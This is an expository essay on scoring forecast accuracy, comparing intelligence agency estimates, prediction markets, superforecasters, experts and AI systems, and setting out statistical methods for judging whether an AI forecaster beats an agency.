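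*Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that, as far as the public knows, US intelligence agencies have never systematically scored their estimates for accuracy. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw analysis across the agencies from 2005 to 2008, wrote that nobody could tell how well individual analysts or units performed. The agencies do check procedure, such as whether analysts described their sources and considered alternatives. They also investigate famous failures, but they pick those cases because something went wrong, so the investigations reveal little about the accuracy of the average report.

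Checking analysts' procedure makes sense if good procedure leads to good forecasts, but there is little evidence that it does. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) graded 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. Successful predictions tended to come from more rigorous work, but rigour correlated only weakly with the precision of the probabilities.

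Another excuse for not scoring estimates is the work involved. In 1969 an intelligence official, Abbot Smith, reckoned that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people could have kept up by scoring one judgement a day each. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), most national security bureaucracies still don't systematically gather the data they would need to find and correct their own biases.

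### Turning words into numbers

When a report gives no numerical probabilities, researchers can ask readers to infer them. In Lehner and colleagues' procedure, researchers first extract each predicted event from a document, keeping its wording. Several readers then study the document, and each writes down the probability that the text implies, setting aside their own opinion. The average is the imputed probability. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor the probabilities, judge whether the event happened. Researchers can then score the imputed probabilities like any other forecasts.

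Here are three of the events they took from a declassified 2007 US estimate on Iraq. The error is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome.

| Event, January 2007 to July 2009 | Readers' probabilities | Average | Did it happen? (two judges) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist what they see as Kurdish encroachment | 90%, 90%, 85% | 88% | yes; don't know | 0.12 |
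| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | no; don't know | 0.83 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% | yes; no | none |

The estimate described Turkey only as "determined" to eliminate the safe haven. Each reader had to guess whether that determination would be enough, and the judges later could not agree whether it had been.

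Lehner and colleagues applied the method to two national intelligence estimates and twelve documents from the private publishers Stratfor and Jane's, which yielded 187 forecasts they could score. The forecasts were well calibrated, with imputed probabilities differing from the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average. But their average error was 0.36, which looks poor given that always answering 50% would result in an error of 0.50.

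They blame the high error on what authors choose to write about. Few authors waste space in a short report on near-certainties, and most prefer to describe what they think will happen, so 61% of the forecasts fell between 70% and 90%. Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes only forecasts of 75%. The expected error is

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375,

and the published forecasts show no discrimination at all, however well the same person would do on a full list of questions. An error score for an agency's reports therefore means little until a rival has answered the same questions.

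### The reports against the analysts' market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the accuracy of intelligence reports with that of the ICPM. They drew 99 questions from 41 reports produced between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report gave the consensus of respected specialists from several agencies.

Because the reports are secret, the researchers illustrate their method with an invented passage, in which analysts write that they "cannot rule out" that one armed group in Country X will confront another's militia. The researchers would turn this into a question about whether a lethal confrontation, meaning at least 100 deaths within a week and at least 10 on each side, will occur before January 1, 2014. A reader must then judge what probability "cannot rule out" implies, and 5% and 40% both seem defensible. At least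 two readers answered 83 of the real questions, and on 22 of these their answers differed by 50 percentage points or more.

The five readers were experienced analysts who took no part in the market and knew less about the subjects than the reports' authors did. For each question they gave four probabilities, always in the same order:

1. their own forecast, before opening the report;
2. the probability that the report implied;
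3. the probability that the report implied in the light of events since its publication;
4. their own forecast again.

The readers also had their normal jobs, and only people with the right clearances could replace them. No question got all five readers, and 16 got only one. Stastny and Lehner compared each imputed probability with the ICPM's price on the day the reader submitted that probability. On average, the market's prices were 0.302 away from the truth and the probabilities imputed from the reports were 0.416 away.

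The traders' fresher news seems to explain little of their lead over the reports, which were between 13 and 237 days old when the questions reached the market. If it explained much, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it was largest, at 0.170, when the delay was shortest and almost vanished when the delay was over 50 days. When the readers allowed for recent events, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394.

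The forecasts from both the intelligence reports and the prediction market were too high overall. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. The reports seemed to give 24 events about a 70% chance, and 8 of them happened. They seemed to give 29 events about a 30% chance, and only 1 happened. The market was better calibrated but still poor. Of the 15 events with a market forecast of about 70%, 4 happened.

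Analysts who write to warn ministers of dangers will mention many things that never happen, and a reader who has to turn "cannot rule out" into a number may well choose one that is too high. The narrow definitions in the questions are less likely to explain the reports' errors, because the reports did slightly worse on the 28 questions where Stastny and Lehner kept the reports' vague language than on the others.

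### Reports or readers?

In a 2019 commentary, Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, reanalysed the same data and scored the readers' personal forecasts alongside the rest. These are the average Brier scores for 258 sets of forecasts, on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| ICPM | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.252 |
| Imputed, allowing for recent events | 0.238 |
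| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The reports, as these readers translated them into probabilities, did no better than answering 50% every time. The ICPM did not do well either. Its tournament score of 0.23 would be about 0.115 on this scale, so its worse score here suggests that these questions were much harder, or that the comparison sampled the market early in each question's life. Someone who knew in advance that about 18% of the events would happen, and answered 18% every time, would have scored about 0.15.

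Surprisingly, the readers' personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, even though the readers worked alone and had not yet opened a report. After they read the reports, their forecasts were more accurate than the market's, though that difference could be chance. It would be odd for reports with such poor forecasts to leave their readers better informed.

Stastny and Lehner also found 37 cases in which a reader's own forecast moved in the opposite direction to the report's apparent conclusion. In 32 of them, the reader's forecast became more accurate. One reader started at 60%, took a report to imply 75%, and then dropped to 25%. Stastny and Lehner argue that readers learned from the reports' analysis of causes even when the reports' forecasts were wrong. Mandel argues that the forecasts imputed to the reports came partly from the readers themselves.

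His most striking evidence is a correlation of 0.98 between the average accuracy of each reader's own forecasts and the average accuracy of the forecasts that the same reader found in the reports. If readers were only copying out what the reports said, the better forecasters should not have found more accurate forecasts in them. They did, as one would expect if readers were partly writing down their own opinions. The fixed order of the questions made this easy, because readers had just given their own forecast when they recorded the report's. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the agencies' apparent skill depended a good deal on whom the researchers recruited.

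Still, the 0.98 correlation is based on only five points, one for each reader. A standard approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.72 to just under 1. The readers also answered different sets of questions. The most accurate reader contributed 75 sets of forecasts and the least accurate 33. A reader who happened to receive reports on countries where surprising events occurred would have scored badly on both kinds of forecast, even with perfect copying. Mandel also found a lower correlation, 0.52, between the personal and imputed probabilities themselves, but it is based on all 258 pairs.

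*A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019) argues that some correlation is inevitable. Suppose someone guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month of the next year, then copies the forecasts perfectly from a weather website. The two lists will agree closely because both have warm summers and cold winters, even though the guesses didn't influence the copying.

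To allow for this, they compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal probabilities, which cannot have influenced the imputed ones. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own personal probabilities. The difference between the squares, 0.43² − 0.26² ≈ 0.12, matches their rough estimate that readers' own views account for about 12% of the variation in the imputed probabilities.

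This answers the 0.52 well, but 12% may be too low because analysts from the same profession tend to share opinions. If two readers both think a regime is doomed, and one lets that opinion influence how they read a report, the resulting number will also correlate with the other reader's opinion. The subtraction then removes some of the bias it was supposed to measure.

Lehner and Stastny also argue that the study measured the reports as readers understood them, and that they never assumed a report has a correct numerical meaning. Analysts who write "fair chance" may have had no number in mind. On that view, even heavy bias among readers would be a reason the reports did worse, not a flaw in the study. This argument is fair if the overseer will only ever see the document, but it is much less helpful if the overseer wants to know whether the analysts understand the situation better than their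 rival does.

Even readers with no opinions of their own would have worsened the reports' score by disagreeing about what the words meant. Suppose a report's authors privately put an event at 30%, and they are exactly right. Three readers translate their words as 10%, 30% and 50%. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for the middle reader and 0.25 for each of the other two. The average is about 0.24, which is worse than the 0.21 expected from the authors' own estimate.

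Random translation errors add their variance to the expected score. The gap between the imputed forecasts and the ICPM was 0.064, so errors with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points would be enough to produce all of it. That is a lot of error, but these readers were often 50 points apart. The 0.114 therefore cannot show that the reports were worse than the market, although they may have been.

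### A Canadian office that wrote the numbers down

The translation problem largely disappears if analysts record their own numbers. Alan Barnes had his analysts do this when he directed a division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In their system, "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. Mandel explains in the magazine Policy Options that the finished reports contained only the words, but the division kept the numbers, partly to remind analysts what the words meant.

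Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used these records to score 1,514 forecasts that fifteen analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. The average Brier score, again from 0 to 1, was 0.074:

0.240 (uncertainty) + 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) = 0.074.

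The analysts' ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't removed about three quarters of the uncertainty about outcomes, and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Senior analysts were better at making this distinction than junior ones.

Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, which was worst on the harder questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected it with the extremizing formula that the Good Judgment Project used. Setting the formula's parameter a to 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%, reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose that setting after seeing the outcomes, so it might do less well on new forecasts. They advise other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records.

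They suspect the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, which covers nearly 1,900 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, suggests that such officials are not cautious by nature. When they gave quick survey answers, mostly about present-day facts, the statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. These were different people answering different questions, but the contrast fits the idea that drafting and review make an agency's forecasts more cautious than its staff's first thoughts.

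Tetlock and Mellers doubted that the Canadian score meant as much as it seemed to. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), they point out that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that more than half earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01. Experts had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only afterwards, and Tetlock and Mellers ask what the questions were harder than. A question about a fatal clash between China and Japan may look easy in hindsight if it resolves as "no", even if one nervous officer could have started the shooting.

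The uncertainty score of 0.240, close to the maximum of 0.25, does not settle this. The analysts wrote their own forecasts, so they could phrase a prediction of no change as something likely to happen or as something unlikely to happen. If nothing changes, "the king will almost certainly keep his throne" counts as an event that happened, and "a war is very unlikely" as one that didn't. An analyst who always predicted no change could mix the two phrasings and appear to discriminate very well.

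The study also left out the vaguest forecasts. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to judge. Another 16% of the forecasts had no number because the analysts had written "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes counted the unnumbered forecasts as 50%, the score rose only to 0.097. So leaving out the unnumbered forecasts does not explain the good result, although 50% is a guess about what "might" means.

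The study also does not show that these analysts were better than the amateurs. Tetlock and Mellers note that the Good Judgment Project's best teams earned similar scores over similar periods. The elite polls scored 0.156, which becomes 0.078 when halved to put it on the same scale. The questions were different, so this near-tie is suggestive at best.

Mandel and Barnes returned to the question of difficulty in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), which covered 3,622 forecasts. They could convert 2,013 of these from verbal terms into numbers, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. They found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy. For example, the analysts were no less skilful in the key judgements, which carry the most authority in a report.

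All of this evidence comes from one government, and other records differ. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US national estimates. The judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) draws on about a decade of the Canadian research. The forecasts were highly accurate whether or not the analysts had attached numbers to them. But accuracy fell substantially when Mandel and Irwin scored the same forecasts on the assumption that the people receiving the reports would interpret the verbal terms for themselves. An AI system that answers 20% doesn't lose accuracy this way. If the agency calls the coup "a real possibility", the overseer should ask the analysts what number they have in mind before deciding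 how far they disagree with the AI system.

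## How often do outsiders forecast better than experts?

The contest between the amateurs and the ICPM is only one case, and an overseer who hears that an AI system beats the experts needs to know whether such claims are usually true. In the Arb review, technicalities and colleagues separated three claims that people who cite the research often merge: that skilled forecasters beat the general public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. Only the third bears directly on the choice between an agency and an AI, and it has the least supporting evidence.

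### Tetlock's "dilettantes"

The idea that outsiders match experts owes a lot to Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over almost twenty years. As Collins explains in *21 Expert Political judgment*, the experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or gain strength at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. They barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third probability, and no better inside their own field than outside it.

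Many readers concluded that amateurs forecast as well as experts, partly because Tetlock called people who forecast outside their field "dilettantes". Gavin Leech, who co-runs Arb, also remembered Tetlock's book as showing that top generalists match experts. When he checked, he found that the main experiment had compared people with PhDs in an area to people with PhDs in other areas. According to his comment on the Arb review, Tetlock doesn't define "dilettante" until the last appendix. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the average dilettante as "still a sophisticated professional". The closest the study came to amateurs was a group of Berkeley undergraduates, who did much worse than the experts.

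So the book is evidence that a specialist on the Middle East has little advantage over a specialist on Latin America when both forecast the Middle East. It doesn't show how well laypeople, such as pharmacists, forecast with Google. Tetlock has since tried to correct the exaggerations. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, he, Karvetski and colleagues agree that the experts struggled to beat "trespassers from other fields" and simple extrapolation from base rates, but deny that the experts did no better than dart-throwing chimps.

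They also scored some forecasts from the same project that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, which Tetlock had gathered in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which would change their borders. This is only weak evidence that the value of expertise varies by subject, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The idea is plausible, though, since whether a country can build a bomb depends a good deal on technical matters that specialists can learn.

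The forecasting horizon matters too. Tetlock's experts struggled to beat guesswork when forecasting three to five years ahead but did better over shorter periods, according to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment's *How to improve the accuracy of predictions in international politics?* The Good Judgment Project's questions had a horizon of about 100 days. The amateurs of 2011 therefore did better than the experts of 2005 partly because they had easier questions.

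### Disease outbreaks

A better test would compare skilled forecasters with people who know the subject on the same questions. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that came close. Between January 2019 and March 2020, 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many US states would have high levels of flu-like illness. Of these volunteers, 54% worked in public health and another 15% had some other health background. The contest also included 132 skilled forecasters, only 11 of whom had a health background. Hypermind, a forecasting company, had vetted them in its own prediction market.

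Sell and colleagues reported who the top forecasters were but did not score the groups against each other. Seven of the ten best forecasters had a health background, about as many as expected if it made no difference, since 69% of all the volunteers had one. Five of the ten were Hypermind's forecasters, who made up less than a quarter of the volunteers. This is weak evidence for forecasting skill over medical knowledge, because five or more would reach the top ten about 6% of the time even if skill made no difference. The winner was a public-health professional who was also one of Hypermind's forecasters.

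*Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Leech and Yagudin, Institute for Progress, 2023) reports the direct comparison, which comes from an unpublished extension of this study. Experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. Leech and Yagudin refer to 217 forecasting problems, but this appears to be the number of possible answers to the 61 questions, so the 3% rests on less data than it seems to. They also point out that these experts had all volunteered for a forecasting contest, so a typical epidemiologist might trail the forecasters by more.

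The method of combining forecasts made far more difference than 3%. On the 54 questions that Sell and colleagues used to compare the crowd with its members, the average volunteer scored 0.466, slightly worse than the 0.465 for giving every answer the same probability. (These scores use a version of the Brier score for questions with several answers, and lower is better.) A plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and a weighted and extremized average scored 0.245, which no individual beat. Experts gain from averaging too. In *Predicting experimental results*, 208 academics forecast the results of 15 experimental treatments, and 96% of them did worse than the group's average forecast. Comparing a crowd of outsiders with a single expert therefore mostly measures the benefit of combining forecasts.

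### Social trends

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested whether social scientists have an advantage in forecasting the trends they study. It used twelve monthly measures of American life, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. In spring 2020, 86 teams of scientists and 802 members of the public received just over three years of past data and forecast the next twelve months.

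Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public. They did better on four of the twelve measures, though a second analysis found substantial evidence of an advantage only for life satisfaction. The study also compared the scientists with three mechanical methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those in the past) and a straight line through past data. The scientists beat all three on only one measure. When 120 teams tried again six months later with newer data, they beat all three methods on five measures.

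The first year of a pandemic was a difficult time to test theories of social change, but it should have made straight-line extrapolation less accurate too. Expertise did help in a narrower sense, because teams with scientific expertise in a particular measure forecast it more accurately than other teams of scientists did.

### Superforecasters against experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores for the first 38 of the 172 questions, which the institute published in 2025. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field had nearly identical accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was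 not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant. However, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

Experts and superforecasters tied overall, but their relative accuracy differed greatly between subjects. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Superforecasters were closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year; superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

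The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but they were right only about AI. This resembles a result from Tetlock's book. According to LeCompte's summary, experts there overestimated the chance of change by more than dilettantes did. The experts may have done better on AI because of real knowledge. Arb suggested in 2022, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could help in complex fields such as machine learning. But the experts may instead have a habit of expecting their own field to move fast, and four questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

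Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists political scientists' forecasts of six events alongside those of three AI systems and Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It gives no accuracy scores, and scores on only six events would be weak evidence of who forecasts better. The experts also had until July 27 to submit their forecasts, so they could use six more weeks of news than one AI system, which made its forecasts on June 16.

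### How well does each claim hold up?

Arb was 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public, and called this almost trivial because people who take up forecasting follow current affairs more closely than most. The 2025 scores strongly support the claim, as does a Norwegian tournament that FFI (2022) ran with 1,375 participants and 240 questions. Its best forecasters worked alone and had no training, yet they were about as accurate as the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters when both forecast at the same stage of a question. The social scientists' failure to beat the public is only weak evidence against the claim, because nobody had picked them for their forecasting skill. However, the claim is of little use to an overseer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems had passed the median member of the public on one leaderboard by October 2025, but this does not show that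 they would beat an intelligence agency.

Arb's 95% confidence that forecasters beat simple models now looks too high as a general claim. Even superforecasters, taken individually, did worse on the 38 questions than a rule that predicts no change. The median of the participants' forecasts did better, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. In *Short-term leprosy forecasting from an expert opinion survey*, a group of experts did about as well as simple statistical methods. These results partly reflect the questions, since leprosy spreads slowly and many of the tournament's questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. As Leech and Yagudin note, statistical models do best when they have plenty of clean data on a stable quantity, and such data is often unavailable. An overseer can easily deal with this uncertainty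 by scoring a simple rule alongside the agency and the AI, because it hardly matters which of them is better if neither beats the rule.

The evidence that forecasters beat experts is thin, and most of it points to a small lead or none. Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the unpublished one with the 3% lead. Leech and Yagudin still suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probabilities. They give the example of Metaculus users, who beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths from Covid-19. But the 2025 result, which they could not have known about, was a tie between forecasters picked for their skill and experts answering in their own fields. In general, outsiders have had a smaller lead in studies where the experts were better at forecasting.

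### Which past cases should count?

In nearly all these studies the challenger was human. An overseer could instead compare the AI system with statistical formulas, which have a much better record against professionals than human outsiders do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The formulas nearly always did at least as well. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies on health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in only 6% to 16%.

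Weather forecasting provides the best public record of new AI systems competing with an established institution. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture will move between the cells. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Anyone can score both against measurements from around the world within days, so a false claim of superiority would soon be exposed. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the most respected physics-based models, put its own AI model into regular operation. It reported that the AI model outperformed the physics-based one on many measures, by up to 20%. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods, also concludes that AI is starting to match and even outperform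 some major weather models.

An overseer would expect different results depending on which of these three groups of cases they relied on. The comparisons of amateurs with experts suggest close to even odds, while the clinical studies and the weather models suggest that the machine will probably win. Conee and Feldman raised this problem about processes that belong to many types at once, and there is no rule for choosing the correct one. But an overseer can ask why the newcomers won in each group, and whether the same cause is present in the case at hand.

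Formulas beat clinicians partly because they treat identical cases identically, which people do not, and partly because researchers could fit them to many past patients or prisoners whose outcomes they knew. Weather models have even more data. There is no comparable data for the coup question, because coups are rare and happen for different reasons in different countries. fp21 names scarce data and the unpredictability of people as the two main obstacles to AI forecasting in geopolitics. An AI system that estimates the chance of a coup from the news does much the same job as an amateur with a search engine, although it can read far more, so the comparison of amateurs with experts is probably the closest match. For a question about how many cholera cases a ministry will report next month, the comparison of formulas with clinicians would be a better match, because there may be years of monthly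 figures.

The weather case also differs from the coup because the AI improved on the institution's forecasts using the institution's own information. The European Centre's AI model starts each forecast from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and the Centre's physics-based system helps to produce that estimate. An AI system that competes with an intelligence agency usually doesn't have access to the agency's files.

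### A starting point in numbers

To combine this evidence with an AI system's own track record, the overseer needs to express it as a prior, meaning a probability distribution that describes what to expect before seeing the record. Let the true gap be

Δ = the experts' expected Brier score − the AI's expected Brier score,

on the 0 to 1 scale and over the same large set of questions. A positive Δ means that the AI is better. A reasonable illustration for questions like the coup is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.

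The mean is 0 because, when both sides were competent and used similar methods, the comparisons mostly ended near a tie. The standard deviation is a rougher judgement, based on the three results that convert most easily into Brier points:

| Comparison | Outsiders' lead | Approximate gap (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecasters and disease experts | 3% | 0.004 |
| Amateurs and intelligence analysts, similar methods | 10% | 0.012 |
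| The Good Judgment Project's best formula and the ICPM | 34.7% | 0.040 |

The first two gaps assume that the experts score 0.12, roughly the ICPM's score on this scale. The 10% is Leech and Yagudin's figure for a fair comparison, and it was not statistically significant. The root mean square of the three gaps is 0.024. Rounding this down to 0.02 partly allows for the fact that Goldstein and colleagues chose the formula in the last row with hindsight.

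With this prior, the AI has a 50% chance of being better than the experts, a 31% chance of being better by more than 0.01, and a 16% chance of being better by more than 0.02. It has about a 2% chance of being better by more than 0.04, which would exceed the most famous result in the field. A gap of 0.02 matters in practice. If the experts always gave exactly the right probability, the AI would have to be off by about 14 percentage points on a typical question to fall 0.02 behind, since 0.14² ≈ 0.02.

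Evidence from more similar cases should move the mean. A mean of 0.01 would be defensible if similar AI systems had already beaten similar institutions in several scored comparisons, or if the question came with the kind of data that weather models have. With the same standard deviation, that gives the AI a 69% chance of being better. A mean of −0.01, which gives it a 31% chance, would suit questions on which secret information has repeatedly proved decisive. Whether Russia would invade Ukraine looks like such a question. US intelligence called the risk of an invasion "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while Metaculus users took until mid-February to put it above 50%. But this is a single case, remembered because the agencies were right, so an overseer should want scores on a full set of such questions before moving the mean far.

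The standard deviation should depend on how hard the questions are. On questions so easy that the experts score 0.03, a gap of 0.02 would be enormous, and keeping the standard deviation in the same proportion to the experts' score would make it 0.005. A wider prior, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.03, is reasonable for a new kind of AI system that nobody has scored on similar questions, because such systems may differ from one another more than crowds of educated amateurs do. A wider prior also gives the AI's own track record more weight.

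## How long a track record is enough, and how does selection distort it?

Suppose an AI system and an agency have answered the same 100 yes/no questions, and the AI's average Brier score is 0.03 better on the 0 to 1 scale. That would be one of the larger leads in the field, since the amateurs' lead over the ICPM was about 0.04. Suppose also that the AI did much better than the agency on some questions and much worse on others, so that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. A handful of lucky outcomes could then produce the whole lead.

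### What a lead over 100 questions is worth

The standard error measures how far luck typically moves an average. If there are N independent questions, and the score differences have a standard deviation of s, then

SE = s / √N = 0.20 / √100 = 0.02.

The AI's lead is therefore one and a half standard errors. If the two sources were equally good, the AI would lead by at least this much about 7% of the time.

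A standard deviation of 0.20 is realistic for sources that often disagree. Let a be the agency's forecast, b the AI's forecast and X the outcome (1 or 0). The AI's lead on one question is

(a − X)² − (b − X)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2X).

In the coup case, with forecasts of 70% and 20%, the AI's lead is 0.45 if there is no coup and −0.55 if there is one, so a single event can change the lead by a full point. *Who has the best probabilities?* uses this formula to show that if two sources' forecasts typically differ by δ, luck gives their average score difference over N questions a standard error of at most δ/√N. If the forecasts usually differ by about 20 percentage points, on questions that could easily go either way, the standard error would be roughly the 0.02 in the example.

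A comparison between two sources is more reliable when both answered the same questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) describes a hypothetical tournament of 100 questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Someone who knew all these probabilities would expect to score 0.1675, but chance would typically move the score up or down by about 0.018, depending on which events happened. An overseer who compared scores from two different sets of questions would have to allow for this luck in both scores, and for any difference in difficulty. When the questions are the same, the unpredictability of the events adds the same amount to both expected scores, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. As *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains, the difference in scores then measures relative accuracy, even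 though nobody learns the true probabilities.

Even on shared questions, skill takes a long time to show. *Who has the best probabilities?* compares a hypothetical "savant", who knows every true probability, with a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off. The savant's expected advantage is only 0.1², or 0.01. On questions near even odds, the worse forecaster beats the savant about 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. The article's author won the 2010 football tournament by 0.002, ahead of a head of department who had been copying the bookmakers' odds, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

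### Combining the record with the prior

The overseer should also take into account the prior, which came from earlier contests between outsiders and experts. Let m be the prior's mean, τ its standard deviation and L the observed lead. The best estimate of the true gap is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed lead:

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

estimate = m + w(L − m)

remaining standard deviation = √w × SE.

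With m = 0 and τ = 0.02, the weight w is 0.5, so the estimated lead shrinks from 0.03 to 0.015. The remaining standard deviation is about 0.014. The probability that the AI is really better is

Φ(0.015 / 0.0141) = Φ(1.06) ≈ 86%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. A "flat" prior treats every possible gap as equally likely beforehand. It leaves the estimate at 0.03 and gives Φ(1.5), or about 93%.

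Other priors that an overseer might defend lead to different answers from the same 100 questions:

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Estimated lead | Chance that the AI is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | flat | 0.030 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.021 | 89% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 86% |
| −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 76% |

All of these favour the AI, so two overseers who disagree about the prior could still agree about which source to prefer. But they might disagree about whether the AI's lead is large enough to justify switching. With the prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, the chance that the AI is better by more than 0.02 is only 36%.

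### How many questions would settle it?

The usual way to plan a test is to choose its power, meaning the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose the true lead is 0.02, and the overseer wants an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level. The number of independent questions needed is

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / Δ)² = (2.8 × 0.20 / 0.02)² = 784.

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a lead must reach to be significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin that lets a true lead clear that bar four times in five. Since the lead is squared in this formula, halving it quadruples the number of questions:

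| True lead | Questions needed if s = 0.20 | Questions needed if s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 196 | 49 |
| 0.02 | 784 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 3,136 | 784 |

The Good Judgment Project's four seasons covered about 480 questions. At that rate, 784 questions would take more than six seasons, and by then the developer would have replaced the AI several times. With 100 questions, a true lead of 0.02 has about a 17% chance of producing a significant result, so an agency would be wrong to treat a non-significant result as proof that it was as good as the AI.

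The 5% level is a convention, though, and an overseer who has to use one source or the other doesn't need to wait for it. They can reasonably prefer a source that has an 86% chance of being better. Waiting for that level makes sense for someone who wants strong evidence before doing something hard to reverse, such as closing the agency's forecasting desk.

A large number of questions can also make a record look stronger than it is. Suppose the developer adds 900 questions on which both sources gave a probability of 2%. Their scores on these questions are identical, so the average lead falls to 0.003 and its standard error to 0.002. The lead is still one and a half standard errors, and the extra questions give the overseer no evidence about which source is better.

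### Linked questions and rare events

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent, but in real question sets they seldom are. Five of the 100 questions might concern one country: whether the president leaves office, parliament closes, the currency collapses, the borders shut and foreign embassies evacuate. A single coup could make the answer to all five "yes". A source that expected the coup would then win five times because of one piece of insight or luck.

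If the questions fall into groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 20 groups of five questions with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the equivalent number of independent questions is 100 / 3, or about 33. The standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.035, the estimated lead falls to 0.0075, and the chance that the AI is better falls from 86% to 67%. An overseer who doesn't know the correlation can average the differences within each group and calculate the standard error from the 20 averages. Scoring a forecast every day doesn't help much, because a hundred daily scores on the same question still depend on one outcome.

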